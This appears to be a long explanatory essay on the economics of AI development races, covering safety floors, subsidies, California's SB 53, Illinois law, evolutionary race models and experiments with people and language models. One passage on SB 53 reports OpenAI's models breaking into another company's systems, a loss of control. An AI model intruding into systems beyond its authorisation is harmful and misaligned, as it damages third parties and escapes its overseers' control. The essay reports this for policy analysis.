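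Much of the case for merging also depends on the winner taking everything. RAND describes an opposing view, in which rivals invest in AGI and imitate the leader until early advantages erode. If the winner in the eight-firm race kept only half of the 100 and all eight firms divided the rest equally, the chance of catastrophe would be 28%, about the same as after merging eight firms into two. The case for merging is therefore weaker if AGI is likely to spread quickly.

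### A credible promise

According to the Harris School's account, a single firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer path, because its rivals should then slow down too. For this to work, the commitment must be convincing.

Suppose one of two firms irrevocably cuts its spending on speed from 27.9% to 25%. The race is now worth more to its rival, which cuts its own spending on speed from 27.9% to 27.3%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 26.2%. The first firm's prospects improve only from 16.3 to 16.4, while its rival's improve from 16.3 to 18.0, so each would rather the other went first. A promise to cut spending on speed to 20% would leave the firm worse off than no promise. A promise helps the firm here only if the cut is small, and even a small cost of proving the promise would cancel the gain.

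In Gan's model of a three-lab race, when one lab holds back, its rivals' responses depend on how the prize is structured and may not reinforce its restraint. It is also hard for a lab to prove that it is using compute for safety. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A rival deciding whether to slow down in response would have needed to see how OpenAI used its chips and to agree with it about which projects counted as safety.

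### A cautious public developer

Governments could also enter the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School article, this is because the project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more careful. The article adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

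If a public developer has as much compute as all the private firms together and spends only 10% of it on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 36% to 30% with eight private firms and from 28% to 25% with two. Nearly all of the improvement with eight firms, and all of it with two, comes from the chance that the public developer wins.

The effect on private firms depends on the critical number. In a race of eight, the firms expect to lose, and a safe public win would hurt them less than the race does, so they become very slightly more careful. In a race of two, the firms expect to gain, and the public developer threatens to take the prize from them, so they raise their spending on speed from 27.9% to 29.6%. A public project is therefore likely to make private rivals more careful only if they already expect to lose from the race.

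All of this assumes that the danger ends once somebody wins. If the losers could still build dangerous systems, a careful public winner would protect the world only while it could keep them from catching up. Jensen and colleagues' result on the price of compute does not depend on this assumption, since it holds whether only the winner or every firm can cause a disaster.

### Taking the compute from customers

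Real labs also use compute to serve customers, so they can do more safety work without doing less capability research. Gan's paper on allocating compute starts from the same split as the three-lab race, with 45% of compute going to customers. In the model, a regulator can move compute from customers to safety, especially early on, when customers lose least. Giving up about two months' worth of customer services this way cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower.

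Taking compute for safety work from capability research is sometimes better than taking it from customers. Slowing research delays the day when the system is finished and its research compute can go to customers, which is a significant loss if they could use that compute at once. But the larger the share of its compute a lab uses for research, the less each cut delays that day. Gan finds that research becomes the better source once its share exceeds about 64%. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

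A cap on total compute lets the lab decide how to divide it between safety and other work. A lab racing for a prize could respond by cutting safety work first, and a regulator that wanted to prevent this would have to set the share of compute for safety directly.

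## Minimum safety standards and how developers respond

A safety floor is a rule that sets the minimum share of compute a lab must spend on safety. In the numerical race, a floor of 0.88 produced exactly the efficient level of precaution, but the firms had no other choices to make and the regulator saw everything they did. Real developers can respond to a floor by changing something it doesn't cover, and other companies can respond too.

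### A weak floor in a supply chain

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supply chain rather than a race between rivals. One firm, the generalist, develops a general-purpose system, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. Neither firm can take a prize from the other, and each earns more when the other does more safety work.

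The regulator first announces the minimum levels of safety. The two firms then agree on how to split the revenue. The generalist raises the system's safety from zero to *g*, and the specialist either raises it further to *f* or walks away, in which case both firms get nothing. Customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with *f*. In one of Laufer and colleagues' numerical cases, revenue equals *f* and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

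- generalist: *f*/2 − *g*²
- specialist: *f*/2 − (*f* − *g*)²

Without a floor, the specialist adds 0.25 of safety, the point at which the next unit costs as much as its half of the extra revenue. It adds that amount whatever the generalist has done, so each unit from the generalist raises the final level by a full unit, and the generalist also adds 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

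A minimum standard set below the product's current safety level can lower safety. Suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, when it already reaches 0.50. If the generalist does no safety work, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 itself. This costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. The generalist earns 0.245 for no safety work, compared with 0.1875 before, so it stops contributing and safety falls to 0.49.

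Once the specialist is doing only the legal minimum, more safety work by the generalist no longer raises the final level of safety. It only saves the specialist money, and the generalist gets none of that saving.

A weaker floor can lower safety further. With a floor of 0.38, the generalist still gains slightly by doing nothing, so safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375, its half of the revenue would be too small to make doing nothing worthwhile, so the floor has no effect. The width of this harmful range depends on how the firms split the revenue. If the generalist gets 20%, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs, for every split that gives both firms a share, there is some weak floor that backfires when imposed on the specialist alone.

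Bargaining doesn't solve this problem, even though the firms can foresee it when they bargain. If they choose a split that gives them equal profits under the 0.49 floor, the specialist gets about three quarters of the revenue and each firm earns only 0.125. The generalist would be better off if it could commit to keep contributing, but it has no reason to do so after the split is fixed.

### Floors on both firms

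A floor on the generalist makes the promise binding. The table keeps the equal split and shows what different floors do:

| Floor | Generalist's safety work | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
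| Generalist 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With minimum safety standards for both the generalist and the specialist, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. These levels maximise the firms' joint profit, but a voluntary agreement to meet them would not hold because the specialist moves last. Once the generalist had done its part, the specialist would add only 0.25, less than agreed. The law therefore works as a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

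A strong floor on the specialist alone also raises final safety to 1, but the generalist then contributes just enough to keep the specialist from quitting. In a version with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues find that a floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three uses. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the generalist prevents these declines.

Both firms prefer a pair of evenly divided floors to no rule when the final level is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5 they would lobby against the rule, and above 2 they would abandon the product. The model includes no disasters or harm to outsiders, so these limits reflect only the safety that customers pay for. If a failure would hurt people who never bought the product, the efficient floor could easily lie in the range that both firms oppose.

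Laufer and colleagues also let the firms invest in performance. In their simulations, when a safety floor applies only to the specialist, the generalist puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the specialist. Their model has only one generalist, but if several were racing each other, rules aimed only at companies that apply AI could let the frontier labs invest still more in speed.

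### Rivals that respond by speeding up

Gan's three-lab race shows how rivals respond to a floor that covers them all. Gan raises every lab's safety share above the usual 5% of compute, while each lab remains free to choose its research share:

| Required safety share | Research share chosen | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if research had stayed at 50% | Chance if a common rule also sets speed |
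|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75.0% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 17.1 months | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 15.8 months | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

The takeoff periods and the column for unchanged research follow from Gan's equations.

With a safety share of 25%, labs build up safety knowledge 62% faster. This lowers the danger at every later stage, so a month of delay prevents less danger than before. The prize and a head start are still worth as much, so labs still accept a month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. They therefore speed up until the race is dangerous enough that a month of delay would again lower the hazard by that amount.

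This offset, the part of a safety gain that developers undo, is about a quarter of the gain at both higher safety shares. Gan finds offsets of 26% to 34% when safety research becomes more productive instead. For example, with each hour of safety research achieving a quarter more, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66% once they responded.

At a 25% safety share, the labs stop at 75% research only because they have run out of compute, which leaves none for serving customers. Serving customers earns the labs nothing in this model, but a real lab would need that revenue and might not speed up as much.

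The danger that remains under the floor comes more from the pace at which the labs were already racing, which the floor doesn't limit, than from the offset. Without any offset, the 25% floor would still leave a 46% chance of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also set the speed.

A safety floor can also lead labs to slow down. Gan considers a case in which safety research is only three quarters as productive as usual. Racing labs then put 95% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 89%. By Gan's equations, requiring a safety share of about 14% would bring safety learning back to its usual speed. The labs would then slow to 50% research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 75%. Without the floor, safety knowledge grows so slowly that a month of delay achieves little. The floor makes delay more useful, and this outweighs the fact that labs have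 less reason to wait when there is less danger left to prevent. A regulator would need to know how productive safety research is to predict whether a floor would make labs speed up or slow down.

If firms in the numerical race undid a quarter of the benefit of the minimum safety standard of 0.88 by going faster, the chance of disaster would be 9.3% instead of 5.9%, about the same as under liability for all harm to others.

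### What a floor needs

A floor can cover only precautions that an inspector can measure. Suppose half of the precautions in the numerical race are visible and half are hidden, and that the two halves are equally costly and effective. A floor of 0.88 applies only to the visible half. Firms leave the hidden half at 0.04, so the average is 0.46 and the chance of disaster is 12.6%, slightly higher than if the firms had agreed on 0.48 themselves and kept to it.

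The share of compute spent on safety is easier to measure than most precautions, but it is only an input, so a lab could meet a 25% requirement with safety work that taught it very little.

Inspection and penalties must together make cheating unprofitable. A firm that secretly drops from 0.88 to 0.04 gains 17.6, so its expected fine has to exceed that. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be above 35. If they catch one in ten, it must be above 176, which is more than the whole prize and probably more than the firm could pay. Better inspection can therefore deter cheating when a firm couldn't pay a large enough fine. If the fine is flat, a firm that decides to cheat does best by dropping all the way to 0.04, because a smaller violation would risk the same fine.

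If the floor covers only one of the two firms, the other stays at 0.04 and the chance of disaster is again 12.6%. The covered firm's profit falls from 20.9 to 3.3, while its rival's rises to 39.4. The covered firm would have good reason to leave the regulator's jurisdiction if it could.

A minimum standard also has to keep up with the technology. If newer systems made the required precautions half as effective, the chance of disaster at 0.88 would rise from 5.9% to 13.0%, even if both firms still complied in full. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that lets an agency revise the tests, provided the agency has the staff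 to do it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The main American law in force is California's *SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they decide that a model is dangerous, how they respond, and how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

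SB 53 therefore goes further than disclosure, because a developer that breaks its own published rules breaks the law. But the state doesn't set how strict those rules must be, and a developer may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the numerical race, a firm free to set its own standard would choose 0.04. Moses (2026) observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

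*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, in which companies design their own practices, government checks their claims, and the evidence informs later policy. Published frameworks could also support an agreement between rivals, since each can read what the others have promised and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance. Such an agreement would still need a quick way to detect cheating, but the law requires only an annual review of the framework.

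According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the full set of duties. The California Legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

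New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

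In the version that reached the second chamber, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* barred auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and barred developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework. Enforcing a minimum safety standard requires this kind of inspection, but the bill doesn't set the standard itself. TechNet, an industry group, complained in the Springfield Business Journal that private auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without established national standards. A minimum set by the state would answer that objection, though companies might like it even less than the audits.

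Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws because they generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. The EU act also requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. This is a minimum standard in principle, but the act sets no numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

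California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies and kill switches for AI models, as Moses reports. A law requiring a working kill switch would be a true safety floor because developers would have to take a specific precaution, but it would not slow the race.

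## Penalties and rewards when the size of the risk is unknown

A safety rule can do more harm than good if the danger turns out to be small. In the numerical race, efficient precaution falls from 0.88 to 0.44 if precaution is only half as effective as the regulator believes. A floor of 0.88 then reduces welfare by 9.7 relative to the efficient level. With no rule, firms that know how effective precaution really is take none, and the welfare loss is the same.

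*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) began a series of race models about this problem. The teams in these models copy whatever has worked well for others, rather than working out the best response to a rival.

### When unsafe work spreads

Two teams race to complete *W* steps of development. Each round, a safe team pays a cost *c* and completes one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and completes *s* steps. The teams also share a market benefit *b* each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie. An unsafe team loses everything with probability *p*.

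Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000. They measure payoffs per round, so a prize won in 67 rounds counts for more than the same prize won in 100:

| A team's approach | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 152.4 × (1 − *p*) | 77 × (1 − *p*) |

The prize accounts for nearly all of these payoffs. Leaving out the rest, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if

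*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%.

Now put 100 such teams in a population and let them race in pairs. From time to time a team compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's approach, with a probability that rises with the difference in payoffs. Very occasionally a team switches at random. In a large population, safe work spreads more easily than unsafe work if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals:

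*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)[*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)], which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%.

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Better for the teams together | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Only the middle range of risk needs a remedy. At a risk of 60%, for example, teams earn 51 a round if they are all safe and 31 if they are all unsafe. But a team that turns unsafe while its rivals stay safe earns 61, so others copy it.

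With more teams in each race, it becomes more likely that at least one is unsafe and wins. For five teams, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower limit stays at 33%.

If the finish is so distant that the market benefit matters more than the prize, teams may be too cautious instead of too reckless. In a long race, teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move can compete with unsafe teams. With no monitoring, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that they outcompete unsafe teams once the risk passes 25%, although unsafe work remains better for everyone up to 50%. Between those two levels, policy would have to encourage risk-taking. In a short race, this strategy doesn't help, because the unsafe rival already has the lead.

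### How penalties over-regulate

The teams in *To regulate or not* can't punish each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets a safe team penalise a rival it has seen working unsafely. The penalty slows both the rival and the team that imposes it. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge might work this way.

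Suppose a safe team penalises an unsafe one, which slows both by one step per round. The safe team stops, and the unsafe team's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The unsafe team still wins, but it needs 198 rounds, so the prize is worth only a third as much to it per round. Safe teams that impose this penalty outcompete unsafe teams at any risk above 60%, compared with 78% for those that don't.

A penalty that slows the punisher less can be too effective. If it slows the unsafe team by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3, the punisher becomes the faster of the two and takes the prize. Punishers then outcompete unsafe teams even if unsafe work carries no risk. At a risk of 10%, an unsafe population would earn 69 per round and a safe one 51, so the penalty pushes teams towards the worse outcome. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It happens because the penalty depends on what a team did and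 not on how dangerous it was. Strict liability would not have this fault, since a firm's expected damages fall as the risk falls.

How often over-regulation would occur depends partly on how payoffs are measured. The 33% limit uses payoffs per round, as if a team that finished early could immediately start another race for an equally large prize. If teams instead counted their total payoff from a single race, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above about 0.65%.

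The limit also leaves out harm to outsiders. In the numerical race, a disaster does outsiders harm equal to 2.5 times the prize. If the same ratio holds here and payoffs are still measured per round, safe work is better for society at any risk above 9.5%. Han and colleagues checked what happens if a disaster also hurts safe rivals and found the same limits for a short race, because a safe team that is losing to an unsafe one has little that a disaster could take away.

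### Rewards for safe rivals

A safe team can instead reward a safe rival by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, at some cost to its own speed. If the reward adds *g* to the rival's speed and costs the giver *h*, two such teams each move at 1 + *g* − *h*. They outcompete unsafe teams if

*p* > 1 − (1 + *g* − *h*)/(3*s*).

Han and colleagues' payoffs imply the following for penalties and rewards of different strengths:

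| Incentive | Speed the giver loses | Change in the other team's speed | Givers outcompete unsafe teams at risks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| Penalty | 1 | −1 | 60% |
| Penalty | 1.5 | −1.5 | 33% |
| Penalty | 0.3 | −1 | 0% |
| Reward | 1 | +1 | 78% |
| Reward | 0.3 | +1 | 62% |
| Reward | 1.5 | +3 | 44% |

A reward helps only if it speeds up the rival more than it slows the giver, whereas a penalty can help even when it hurts both equally. Safe teams can also accept rewards without giving any. These teams displace the givers, and at risks below 78% unsafe teams then displace the non-givers. In Han and colleagues' simulations, penalties usually reduce unsafe work in the middle range at least as much as rewards do. The exceptions are rewards that slow the giver a lot and speed up the rival far more.

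Rewards don't stop unsafe work from spreading when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore call rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown. This is common with a new technology, because its effects become clear only after people use it widely. Han and colleagues see a stronger case for penalties when the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

This conclusion doesn't readily apply to government rewards. Rewards are harmless at low risk in the model largely because teams soon stop giving them, whereas a government could keep paying. In the numerical race, if precaution is half as effective as the regulator thinks, a subsidy of 42 wastes 5.1 of welfare, the same as a charge of 42. A cash reward can therefore over-regulate as much as a fine. A reward that makes safe work faster is different because it reduces what society gives up for safety.

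### Penalties only for broken promises

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found a way to use penalties without knowing the size of the risk. Before a race, each of two teams can offer to pledge to work safely, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a team breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside institution penalizes it. A team that refuses to pledge can work unsafely without penalty, but its rival will then do the same.

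The payoffs above show why this works. A team that refuses always ends up in an unsafe race and earns 77 × (1 − *p*). A team willing to pledge earns the same against a refuser but 51 against another willing team, less the small cost of pledging. Pledging is therefore the better choice when 51 exceeds 77 × (1 − *p*), which is also when safe work is better for both teams. Teams pledge at a risk of 60%, where refusing earns 31, but refuse at 10%, where refusing earns 69.

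The regulator no longer needs to estimate the risk, but the teams still have to learn from experience which approach benefits them most. The penalty must also be strong enough to deter teams from breaking their safety pledges. Han and colleagues find that some teams pledge and then work unsafely when the penalty harms the punisher as much as the offender.

Harm to outsiders is a larger problem for this scheme. Suppose the risk is 20% and a disaster would do outsiders harm worth 2.5 times the prize. Safe work would then be better for society, but both teams would refuse to pledge. Only a compulsory pledge would help, and deciding when to impose one requires an estimate of the risk. California's SB 53 is partly compulsory in this sense, because large developers must make a pledge, but they can still promise little.

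### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play a similar race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other person. Every round, each player chose either safe work, which moved them one step, or unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps, and then saw the other's choice.

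Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4, and the safe one earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner could lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of this was the share of rounds it had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

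Consider players who either always work safely or always work unsafely, and let *p* be the maximum risk. Over nine rounds, two safe players expect 59 each and two unsafe players 68 × (1 − *p*). If only one is unsafe, it expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*) and the safe player 5.4. Comparing these payoffs gives three thresholds:

- Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 0.132.
- Mutual safe work is an equilibrium if *p* is at least 0.515.
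- Mutual unsafe work is an equilibrium if *p* is at most 0.921.

At 10%, unsafe work is the only equilibrium, while at 60% and 90%, safe and unsafe work are both equilibria. Allowing players to copy each other changes the prediction. At 90%, a player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival loses by half a step but expects 16.6 points, compared with the winner's 11.8.

People responded far less to the risk than this suggests. From the second round on, they chose unsafe work 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the two higher levels and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. Once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics, the 10% group no longer differs significantly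 from the others. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how they played either.

The paper's main finding, that players who fall behind choose unsafe work more often, came from a search through the data after these planned tests failed. After a round in which both players had worked safely, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing unsafe work. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just worked unsafely, those further ahead were more likely to do so again. A simpler analysis, which assumes race position has the same effect whatever the players did last, finds no sign that falling behind makes people less safe.

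There is better evidence that players respond to each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe work were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it. In the preplanned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being riskier throughout, the ratio falls to 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was 54%, close to the human rate of 56%, and the rates for three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

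The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table compares five of them with people and with an evolutionary model in which players can copy a rival's last move:

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
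| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It worked unsafely in nearly every round when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average rate of unsafe work was 33%, which implies that it was also mostly safe at 60% risk, so at each level it chose the option with the highest payoff for both players.

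Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races of three, four and five competitors, GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. The wording of the instructions mattered far more. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk rather than avoided it raised unsafe work by 51 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a small model outside this group, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers warn against treating the results as evidence of how real AI companies behave.

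### From many teams to a few firms

Imitation is a doubtful model of how a few AI labs behave. In the evolutionary models, teams copy one another according to expected payoffs, which include the chance of disaster, but real firms see only what has happened so far. If four labs each took a 10% risk, there would be a 66% chance that none had a disaster, in which case unsafe work would seem to have no downside. Firms that copied visible success would then take more risk than the models predict, and they could not learn from the first disaster if no one survived it.

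However, the middle range exists even if firms do not imitate each other. With the payoffs in Han and colleagues' first model, two firms that calculate their best responses both work unsafely at any risk below about 67%. Above that, both working safely is also an equilibrium. Private and shared interests therefore still conflict when the risk is between 33% and 67%.

The assumption that all teams are alike is harder to defend. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places teams on networks because real companies differ greatly in power and influence. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists as open questions how users' trust and public scandals would change the race. Loss of trust or a scandal could punish a careless firm without a regulator.

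Every player in the experiment had a rival and a prize to win, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe work was due to competition. Players also risked a few pounds of their own and could harm nobody else. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments, arguing that people respond to others' unsafe work by working unsafely themselves, but they did not test any of these measures. A version in which some pairs could make binding pledges would directly test the recommendation on commitments.

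## Safety subsidies when safety research also speeds up capabilities

In the numerical race, firms choose the efficient precaution level of 0.88 whether the state pays them 42 per unit of precaution or charges them 42 for each unit they omit, but the subsidy costs the state 73.9. If each dollar of public money costs the economy an extra 30 cents because taxes discourage work and investment, the subsidy uses up 22 of the 28.7 in welfare that efficient precaution produces. The state would then do better to offer about 26 per unit and accept precaution of 0.56, which leaves welfare at 14.9.

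Paying only for precaution above a baseline is cheaper, but the baseline can't be too high. A firm gains 17.6 by cutting its precaution from 0.88 to 0.04, so a subsidy worth less than that would not keep it at 0.88. The highest baseline that still keeps firms at 0.88 is 0.46. The subsidy then costs 35.3, and welfare is 18.1 after subtracting the cost of raising the money.

The subsidy also makes racing more profitable. Even with the baseline, each firm earns 39.4, compared with 20.9 in the open race. New firms may therefore want to join, which would increase the danger in Gan's calibrated race.

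A firm might also take the money and do capability work instead. A lump-sum grant would leave precaution at 0.04, because it changes neither the cost nor the value of the next unit. A subsidy per unit works only if inspectors can recognise safety work. Suppose a firm claims to have taken every precaution, and half of its false claims succeed. The firm earns 42 for each real unit and an average of 21 for each false one, so it gains only 21 more by doing the real work. Precaution falls to 0.46, but the state still pays 61.3. With a charge, precaution would also be only 0.46, but the state would collect 22.7.

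### When safety work adds speed

Even genuine safety research can speed up an AI race, because it can also make systems more capable or faster to build. Capability spillover is the extent to which it does so. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the example of training language models on users' preferences. This can make a model better behaved, but it can also make the model more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

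Spillover changes two numbers in the race. A firm gives up less of its chance of winning when it does safety work, so *k* falls. The extra speed also adds danger, so each unit of safety work prevents less harm on balance and *m* falls. The right subsidy is

*m*(*L* + *H*) + *kV*,

which covers the harm prevented to others and the winning chances given up.

Suppose safety work recovers half of the lost winning chance, so *k* falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and its side effects cut *m* from 0.08 to 0.05. Efficient precaution is then 0.05 × 550/50 = 0.55, and the right subsidy is 20 + 5 = 25. The table adds two kinds of work that help a firm win:

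| Effect of safety work | *m* | *k* | Precaution without a subsidy | Efficient precaution | Right subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 42 |
| Recovers half the lost winning chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 25 |
| Helps the firm win | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 15 |
| Helps the firm win but adds more danger than it removes | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0 | None |

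In the last row, firms do some of this work even without a subsidy because it helps them win. Only a charge of at least 3.5 per unit would stop them.

In the second case, a state that overlooked spillover and kept paying a subsidy of 42 would get precaution of 0.89 and welfare of −0.7. Welfare would be 5.1 under the right subsidy and −7.4 under none. If spillover cut *m* to 0.04 instead, the subsidy of 42 would do no better than paying nothing, and if *m* fell below 0.04, it would do worse.

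The example gives no value to faster progress. In Gan's model of how one regulated lab divides its compute, customers lose services when development slows, and there is a limit on how late each milestone may arrive. Spillover from safety research to capabilities shortens the delay and reduces customers' losses, so a regulator that knew about it would ask for more safety work. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without spillover, a regulator that commits to fixed shares of compute before knowing which version is true adds at most 0.28 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in the main calculations. In the other three, it adds 7.2 to 10.7 points.

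### Cheaper compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues study a discount on compute, which is a subsidy that developers can spend on anything. In their model, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, while in another version only the winner can.

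The condition for a compute tax implies that giving identical developers a discount raises the risk if safety gets harder fast enough as performance rises (*θ* > *α*/*β*).

The following figures apply Jensen and colleagues' main version to invented values, with *α* = *β* = 0.5, *θ* = 1, *A* = 2, *B* = 1 and *d* = 0.5:

| Who gets cheaper compute | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.0% |
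| Both developers, half price for any use | 36.0% |
| Both developers, half price for safety only | 32.8% |
| One developer, half price for any use | 35.7% |
| One developer, a tenth of the price for any use | 32.9% |

A discount limited to safety lowers the risk, but the whole benefit disappears if developers can pass off performance work as safety work.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as the state likes. Once its rival can barely compete, the favoured developer needs little extra performance to win, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger when *θ* is high, because the favoured developer first uses the discount to compete. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize doesn't grow with performance. A developer that earned more from a better system would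 have reason to keep improving it after its rival had fallen behind.

When developers differ, a moderate subsidy can have surprising effects. The next table keeps the same values except for one difference between the developers, and halves the price of compute for one of them:

| Difference between the developers | No subsidy | Subsidy to the developer described | Subsidy to its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
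| One is twice as productive at raising performance | 38.0% | 37.0% | 38.4% |
| One loses twice as much from a disaster | 31.3% | 31.9% | 30.1% |

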